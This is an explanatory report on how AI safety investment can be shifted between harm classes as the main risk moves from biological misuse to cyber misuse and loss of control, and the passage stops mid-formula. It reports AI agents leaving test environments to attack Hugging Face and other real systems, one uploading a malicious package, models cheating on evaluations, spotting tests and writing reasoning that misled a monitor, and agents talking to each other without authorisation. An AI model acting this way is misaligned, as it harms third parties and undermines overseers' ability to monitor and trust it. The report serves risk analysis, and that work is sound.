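# Reallocating AI safety investment when the main risk moves from one class of harm to another

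## What is being allocated, and how the main AI risk has moved

AI safety investment is the money, skilled staff, computing power ("compute") and management attention that organisations spend on reducing harm from artificial intelligence. These harms have little in common. For example, one team tries to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen, while another tries to stop an AI system from accessing computers without being told to. Both teams need engineers, test runs and the attention of whoever decides when a model is released, and all of these are limited. Organisations therefore divide their resources among harm classes, which are groups of harms that share a cause and call for similar defences.

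Any such division goes out of date because AI systems keep gaining abilities. Between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, the most prominent danger in AI companies' announcements moved from biological weapons to hacking, and then towards AI systems that act against their developers' wishes or speed up the building of their own successors. A company that had hired biologists in 2025 had to decide whether its next hires should be biologists too. In theory, the right answer is the target allocation, the division of investment that would be best if moving it cost nothing. In practice, moving it is expensive, and proof that the risk has moved tends to come late.

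### Who decides, and what they can move

AI companies have the most direct control because they employ the people and own the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with four main headings: security (against theft or sabotage of the models), safeguards (against dangerous use), alignment (getting the models to behave as intended) and policy. In October 2023, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its safety work as split among three teams: a new Preparedness team to study and monitor catastrophic risks, a Safety Systems team to make models safe to deploy, and a Superalignment team for future systems smarter than people.

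These kinds of defence don't correspond one-to-one with harm classes. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can use them to help make a bioweapon or break into computer systems, without the company's restrictions. Protecting the weights is therefore shared work, meaning work that reduces risk in several harm classes at once, and spending on it can't accurately be counted entirely under biology or entirely under cyber.

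Reallocation inside a company can be as simple as delaying a project. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to move those resources to a broad programme of security improvements, where it expected a larger safety benefit. A company can compare classes of harm in the same way, using marginal risk reduction, which is how much risk falls when one more unit of investment goes to a given class.

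Government institutes mostly reallocate expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, names the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as an outside evaluator of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. An institute can move its testers from biology to control problems, but only if a company gives them access to the model. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support deeper access for independent evaluators, including how to fund them.

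Grantmakers, mainly foundations and individual donors, fund outside researchers, whom they cannot reassign. To shift their investment to a different risk, they can decline to renew one grant, announce another, and wait for a strong applicant.

### The harm classes

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In biological and chemical misuse, the person wants help making or spreading a weapon. In cyber misuse, the person wants help finding flaws in software and breaking in. These are separate classes of harm because countering them takes different expertise, such as virology for a biological weapon and computer security for ransomware.

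Persuasion risk comes from AI that changes what large numbers of people believe or do in ways that harm them. Companies disagree about how much formal attention it deserves. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks, while Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts harmfully against the intentions of its developers and users, who cannot reliably stop it. The Google DeepMind update also covers a version of this, in which misaligned models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

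AI that speeds up AI research is a risk because new capabilities could arrive before the defences against them. Anthropic writes in its roadmap, "Speed itself could become an important risk factor." Unlike the other classes on the list, faster research does not itself injure anyone, but an increase in this risk makes every other class harder to manage.

The last class is slower social harms, such as the concentration of power in a few hands or the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions. This gradual loss differs from loss of control as defined above because it can happen without any AI system misbehaving. People could hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a longer report on AI safety, classes such harms as "structural risks", where no single person or system is at fault, and assigns the remedy more to society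 at large than to AI developers. It lists plain mistakes separately and leaves them to ordinary safety engineering.

Slow harms are less likely to make companies' lists of priority risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a capability priority tracking only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Concentration of power may well be irremediable, but it is neither quick nor easy to measure. The categories OpenAI chose to track are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These are reasonable choices for a company that needs tests it can run before a launch, but they mean that no rating would change if the slow harms got worse.

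The classes of harm overlap. For example, if an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) hacks a computer without being told to, the result is cyber harm caused by loss of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved.

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to act on its own, after which the episode looks much like one in which the AI went wrong unprompted. Much of the technical work overlaps too, since a system that monitors for suspicious users shares most of its machinery with one that monitors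 for suspicious AI behaviour. He also pointed out that a single class of harm can call for opposite defences. Someone worried about terrorists building bioweapons will want to restrict openly available models, but someone worried about states may want open models for the defenders, because states will get the AI either way.

Ngo is right about the monitoring, and it is a good reason to fund shared work. But the distinction between misuse and misalignment still matters when deciding how to spend a budget. Screening customers does nothing about an agent that attacks a third party during an in-house test, because there is no customer. Better alignment training is a weak defence against a thief who has the weights and can retrain the model. *Risk Areas* separates the two in about the right place, by whether the adversary is the user (misuse) or the AI system (misalignment).

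### From biology to hacking to automated research

The easiest way to follow how the main concern has changed is through thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, written down in advance, at which an organisation has said it will act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for each tracked category, High and Critical. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

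In 2023 no class of harm stood out as the main risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave equal prominence to cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Biological risk became the most prominent in mid-2025. OpenAI set out its preparations for it in June. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, and as a precaution treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5's main reasoning model the same way.

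Cybersecurity came next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* placed that coding model below High in cybersecurity but predicted that models would reach that level "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

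In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents left their test environment and compromised the platform's systems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes this as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes it more neutrally as an attempt to complete a task. OpenAI afterwards paused some training and tightened its controls. It also reported that, according to its own later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is correct, the gap was in how the company ran its models in-house, where defences against misuse by customers do not apply.

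On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, a different model then in development. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it listed the attack and the Astra findings as separate signs of growing risk. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The move from High to Critical had taken just under seven months.

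So improvement in one ability, breaking into computers, had raised the risk of two classes of harm in a single summer. A model that is better at this is more useful to criminals and more dangerous when it ignores its instructions. *Path to Astra* accordingly has separate sections on abuse by users and misaligned actions by the model, each with its own safeguards.

By autumn, attention had shifted to AI systems that do AI research. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents were taking on complex tasks and accelerating experiments across its research teams. On 19 October, Anthropic set itself a new goal of developing a policy framework by January 2027 to target the pace of AI development directly. It explained that automated research could push progress ahead of both governance and safety work. It thought it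 plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated the larger of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with that rating. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, nearly two months earlier, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, which is a loss-of-control concern.

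A week later, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between AI power and human control. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, the sources also worried about AI systems designing their own successors, though nobody has yet achieved that without human involvement. Company staff are well placed to know, but they are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the unreleased models.

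The newest step, from around 1 December 2026, is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people understood too little of it. This broadens the usual idea of loss of control, in which a system does something its developers did not intend. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), noted that the post appeared hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented legislative proposals on the pace of development. It also noted that outsiders cannot verify the capability scores OpenAI proposed as a basis for the limits.

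This history relies heavily on one company, and another company's papers would give a different order. Google DeepMind was already writing protocols for models that resist their operators in September 2025, five months before OpenAI treated any launch as High in cyber. A rating records what a model can do, or might be able to do. The risk also depends on who wants to do harm, how the model tends to behave, and what would prevent the harm. The dates above show when a company decided to act, which could be some time before or after the danger changed.

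### What "the risk has shifted" can mean

People use the word "shift" for three different events: a rise in the absolute risk from a class of harm, a rise in its share of total risk, or a rise only in the attention people pay to it. Some invented numbers, in arbitrary units of expected harm per year, show how differently absolute risk and share can change.

| Harm class | Risk, year 1 | Share, year 1 | Risk, year 2 | Share, year 2 |
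|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 10 | 40% | 10 | 20% |
| Cyber misuse | 10 | 40% | 30 | 60% |
| Loss of control | 5 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 25 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

The risk from cyber misuse has grown in both absolute size and share of the total. Loss of control has doubled in size but its share is unchanged, so a manager who looks only at shares would see no reason to act. Biological misuse is as dangerous as before, even though its share has halved. A share can also rise when no risk has grown. If better defences had cut cyber misuse from 10 to 2 and the other classes had stayed at their year 1 values, the share for biological misuse would have risen from 40% to 59%.

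A rise in absolute risk and a rise in share support different decisions. A rise in absolute risk can justify spending more in total. In the table, total risk has doubled, and an organisation whose budget had also doubled could triple its cyber work without taking anyone off biology. A change in shares becomes an argument for moving investment when the budget is roughly fixed, but the argument is still incomplete because it leaves out how much the money would reduce each risk. A risk of 30 that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less of the next million dollars than a risk of 10 with a cheap fix.

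Attention is the least reliable of the three. After the Axios report of 24 November, Representative Greg Casar called on fellow Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI laboratories, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year. The models had not become more dangerous that day, but the report may have carried real information about a risk that had grown earlier. IBTimes UK cites one commentator, Andrew Curran, who dates the change of mood among the laboratory staff he knows to June, which would put the politicians about five months behind. His personal acquaintances are thin evidence, but his account fits the order of events, since agents attacked Hugging Face in July and lawmakers were making these demands in late November. A grantmaker who waited for the headlines would have acted late, and following every headline would have meant moving money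 all year.

Whichever kind of shift has happened, the older risk seldom falls because a newer one has grown. OpenAI was still using its High rating for biology sixteen months after it first treated a model as High in that area. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are rated High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cyber, and that the larger one also has a rating for self-improvement. Models keep their knowledge of biology as they get better at code. The newer risk can also increase the older one, since an attacker with a strong hacking model has a better chance of stealing the weights of a model that knows a lot about pathogens.

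The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the new models probably don't belong at Critical in biology but isn't confident of that, and admits to being less worried about it because they are already at Critical in cyber. This is partly reasonable, because a Critical rating brings stricter controls for the whole model. But only some of those controls address both risks, since a filter that catches requests for hacking help won't catch questions about biological viruses.

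An older risk can fall because defences improve or because models become less inclined to do the harmful thing. In a test OpenAI built from the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model without its production safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs, while the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra did so in none. That would be good news about loss of control if behaviour in tests carries over to real work. As a reason for doubt, thezvi points out that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

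Sometimes a risk stays the same but defending against it takes less time. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system for finding weaknesses in the filters that guard its models against biological misuse. The system matched or beat the best submission from human testers in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the humans. Saving that much time could free skilled people for other work without anyone having to claim that the biological danger had passed.

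## Measuring how much risk each class of harm carries

Nobody can observe the risk from a class of harm directly. The worst events, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, have not happened, and the victims of smaller ones may not know that AI played a part. An organisation sees only partial signs, such as how well a model does on hacking tests or how often an agent oversteps its instructions. To estimate risk from these signs, it helps to divide the path from a model's abilities to actual harm into steps and look for an indicator of each.

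### The chain from capability to harm

The chain starts with capability, meaning what a model can do. The second link is use or behaviour, where either a person tries to use the model to cause harm or the model acts harmfully unprompted. The third is reach, meaning what that person or model can access, such as a laboratory or the open internet. The fourth is the defences, and the last is the size of the damage if the defences fail.

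| Link | Indicator for misuse | Indicator for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success on hacking or laboratory tasks | Length of task a model can finish without help |
| Use or behaviour | Reports of attackers using AI | Share of test runs in which a model takes a forbidden action |
| Reach | How far freely downloadable models lag behind the best | Permissions and internet access that agents have |
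| Defences | Share of dangerous requests that filters block | Share of harmful actions that monitors catch |
| Damage | Loss per successful attack | Outside systems affected per incident |

A rough formula connects the links:

Expected harm per year = attempts × share with the necessary reach × chance that the model is capable enough × chance that the defences fail × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 200 groups a year try to break into companies with AI. Half of them have the reach they need, the model is capable enough in 20% of those cases, the defences fail 10% of the time, and each success costs $5 million. That gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 successful attacks, or $10 million of expected harm. If models improve until they are capable enough in 60% of cases, the expected harm triples to $30 million. But if defenders also cut their failure rate from 10% to 3%, the expected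 harm is $9 million, slightly less than at the start. A threefold rise in capability therefore doesn't by itself mean a threefold rise in risk.

The links also affect each other. Better models attract more attackers, and companies give those models wider permissions. If the number of attempts doubled while capability tripled, and the defences stayed the same, expected harm would rise sixfold, but anyone who tracked only capability would expect it to triple.

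### Cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is the best measured of the three classes, because hacking tests are easy to repeat and a computer can score them. The most useful series of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives models self-contained hacking problems and rates each problem by the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

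In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

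The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. The measurement is weakest at the top of the scale, where only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Once models pass the top of a test, their scores level off whether or not they are still improving, and a manager could mistake this for a slowdown.

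AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into over many steps. One range, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. That change alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two models that each had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished another range, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Because this improvement came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested, an organisation that tests models only at launch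 could have missed it.

The latest result is much stronger. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder cyber range with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least roughly 78% under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Computing costs this low would deter few attackers.

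AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). At that rate, a test can take longer to build than it stays useful.

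The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break into outer machines first. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned that the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

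AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better tools or a human helper could all improve a model's performance. But some hacking scores are also too high because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to do things outside the scope of the task. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that gets the answer by exploiting the test environment can receive credit for a skill it doesn't have, so testers have to read what the models did as well as count the successes.

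*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software systems with no planted flaws. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier. These results agree with AISI's on the direction of change but suggest that the strongest real-world targets are still beyond these models when they work alone.

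AI models can do more than attackers have visibly used them for. Whitehouse (2026) wrote in *CTO at NCSC Summary* on 14 November that a variety of attackers were using AI agents to break into systems quickly and at scale, but that the flaws they found were well understood and unsophisticated. This gap could close as stronger models spread. In mid-2026, AISI found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

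If the shorter lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps. The lag is still worth considering alongside the test scores, because a company cannot switch off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

We have the least evidence about damage. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, and Engadget says one such attack took some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days. But nobody can estimate an annual loss from these reports without knowing how many attacks failed, how much each successful one cost, and how many would have succeeded without AI.

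### Biological misuse

Biological risk is harder to measure because the decisive work happens in a laboratory. Models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests can't show whether a beginner could follow the advice with real cells and equipment. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

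Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

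Because so few people succeeded, the trial's estimate is imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, AI could have cut success to 1.6% or raised it to 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold boost from those models, but it cannot exclude a doubling. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

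The smaller results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of people without AI.

Participants using AI models struggled to assemble DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Better models may stop giving wrong sequences, so the result could go out of date quickly. Participants used models from summer 2025, which companies had replaced several times by December 2026.

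A different measure is much more alarming. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which covered the institute's December 2025 trends report. This is compatible with the trial, since a person can write a good plan and still kill the cells when carrying it out. But the choice of measure can decide the budget, because a biosecurity team could cite the fivefold figure and a team competing for its money could cite the 5.2%, both from sound work.

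The trial also held most of the other links fixed. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone attacker would have to find or build. They worked without human guidance, whereas a terrorist group might recruit a trained biologist. The trial did not address how AI affects the work of trained biologists.

AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models works well as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it. The number of people who would try to cause harm is unknown. Even with a good estimate of how much AI helps a beginner, the risk remains uncertain by a large factor if the number of determined beginners could be 5 or 500.

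### Loss of control

For loss of control, the links are harder to separate because a more capable model may also behave differently, and its owners are likely to trust it with more. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why this risk grows with capability.

- Severe misalignment becomes more likely. Models that can do more reasoning out of their developers' sight have a better chance of deceiving them without anyone noticing or training the behaviour away. Some of the methods that make models more capable, such as long stretches of trial-and-error training, may also make misalignment more likely.
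- Companies use better models more, and for more important work. People check less of what the models do, and the models get wider permissions.
- A more capable model can do more damage if it tries. It is better at quietly sabotaging security or safety research, better at escaping its operators' control, and better placed to gain power afterwards.

These reasons correspond to the behaviour, reach and capability links, so their effects multiply. Redwood Research offers one researcher's rough, very uncertain guesses of how fast the total risk could rise if a company made no special effort to prevent it. For AI that triples the speed of AI research, the risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The equivalent chance is 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AI just able to automate the research fully. A hundredfold rise within a few generations of models would outpace any budget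 that grows by a fifth each year.

The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about how models behave. Besides the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

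Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, so the incidents only weakly support Redwood's concern about strategic deception. They are better evidence about reach, because each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and one set-up mistake was enough to connect the model to the outside world.

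They also show that behaviour doesn't simply get worse as models improve. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Mythos 5's rate may have been higher partly because Anthropic had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic now calls that omission a mistake.

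By contrast, AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Behaviour needs to be measured again for each model, since the previous model's score is a poor guide.

A serious weakness of those measurements is that models often recognise that they are being tested. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation, they had first correctly stated that the environment was fake. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, because it expects to be watched, or worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The 31% could therefore be too high or too low.

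Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation as too strong. When it edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

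Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic has since added one, but the next failure may depend on another combination that nobody has thought to test. A clean pre-release result is therefore modest evidence of safety, and it is weakest for situations unlike those in the tests.

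Anthropic also did not notice the incidents as they happened. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to Casar (2026), a letter from the US congressman to Anthropic's chief executive. The earliest case known at that point was from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found another from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Casar also cites OpenAI's own report that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but nobody escalated it.

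Automated monitoring helps, but models can mislead it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record and found it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look like a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can stop a run in progress caught the behaviour reliably. An organisation that tracks how well its defences work should therefore record which monitor it tested and what information the monitor was given.

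Testing can cause incidents. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The exercise covered 122 runs using seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most testing by 1 October. The pause was sensible, but it meant fewer measurements when decision-makers had most reason to want them.

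### Comparing the classes

The indicators so far are in different units, such as laboratory success rates and doubling times, so comparing them directly can't show which class of harm deserves the next hire. Incident databases, expert surveys and forecasting panels all offer a common scale, and each works for a different kind of harm.

An incident database, such as the public AI Incident Database, collects reports of harm so that people can count and sort them. This works well for frequent, visible harms such as fraud, but badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, yet after a decade the database would almost certainly contain no such pandemic, so the absence of entries is weak evidence that biological risk is low.

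Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. If 20 incidents happen each year and reviewers go from finding 10% of them to finding 50%, the recorded number rises from 2 to 10 even though the danger hasn't changed. This also distorts comparisons between classes, because a company can search its own records for misbehaving agents but has no records of what criminals do with downloaded models on their own machines.

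Dividing by the number of cases searched gives a useful rate only if those cases are relevant. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. It then widened the search to 481 million records of many kinds and confirmed a total of seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The smaller rate is a poor measure of the risk in hacking tests, because most of the added records came from other work. A useful database entry would give the number of comparable runs, how many of them were checked, and how long the incident went unnoticed.

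Expert surveys can cover harms that have not happened yet. A survey can ask for the probability that each class causes, say, 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within five years. The answers are directly comparable if respondents assume the same defences. Redwood Research's 5% guess assumes that a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Comparing it with a biologist's estimate that assumes working filters and DNA screening would make loss of control look worse simply because the assumptions differ. A good survey specifies which defences to assume, asks every expert about every class, and reports the answers by field, since specialists may overrate the danger they study.

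Forecasting panels add a way to check whose judgement to trust. Members give probabilities for events with clear outcomes, and the organisers score them afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. AISI's prediction about its hardest range is the kind of forecast a panel could score. One miss proves little about the institute's general judgement, but repeated underestimates would be a reason to raise its other estimates.

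Panels can forecast the indicators, such as whether a downloadable model will finish *The Last Ones* by June, because no one can score forecasts of extinction or of a once-in-a-century attack in time to be useful. When an organisation then asks about the harms themselves, it can give more weight to the forecasters who did well on the indicator questions. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to rare disasters, so the resulting estimates should remain ranges.

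The table below lists the main indicators as of early December 2026. The biology trial is more than a year older than the latest cyber result, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the classes of harm. Part of the apparent shift from biology to cyber arises because cyber was measured more recently.

| Harm class | Indicator | Latest value | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Doubling time of AISI's 80% time horizon | 4.7 months, with two later models above the trend | February 2026, updated in May | Models have reached the top of the test |
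| Cyber misuse | Success on AISI's Zero Energy range | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 | No human defenders, and a set-up error helped the models |
| Cyber misuse | Lag of downloadable models, from AISI | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | May not hold for the latest jumps |
| Biological misuse | Novices completing the core virus tasks, from Hong and colleagues | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Trial in summer 2025 | Old models and only nine successes |
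| Biological misuse | Non-experts writing a workable virus plan, from Transformer | Almost five times likelier with AI | December 2025 | A plan is easier than the laboratory work |
| Loss of control | Severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercise | 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Models correctly suspect a simulation |
| Loss of control | Known break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests | Four incidents, seven runs | September 2026 | The count depends on how hard people search |

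## Deciding whether a shift is real enough to act on

Indicators of risk move all the time, and much of the movement is chance. If a company records one serious hacking incident in March and three in April, the danger may have grown or April may have been unlucky. An organisation that reacts to every bad month will have false alarms, where it decides that risk has shifted when it has not. If it waits for more data, it lengthens the detection delay, the time between a real shift and the decision that it has happened. With the same data, an organisation can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting a longer detection delay, and vice versa.

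An organisation can use a statistical rule, the judgement of experienced people, or thresholds written down in advance to decide whether a shift is real enough to act on. Most organisations combine all three, but it helps to understand how each can fail.

### A rule for counting incidents

The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, suits any harm that happens often enough to count. It keeps a running total of how far each month's count is above or below the usual level, because one high month proves little but several slightly high months in a row can indicate a real shift.

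Suppose a company normally has 2 serious incidents a month and wants to know quickly if the rate has doubled to 4. It first works out a reference value, where ln is the natural logarithm:

Reference value = (feared level − baseline) ÷ ln(feared level ÷ baseline) = 2 ÷ ln 2 = 2.885

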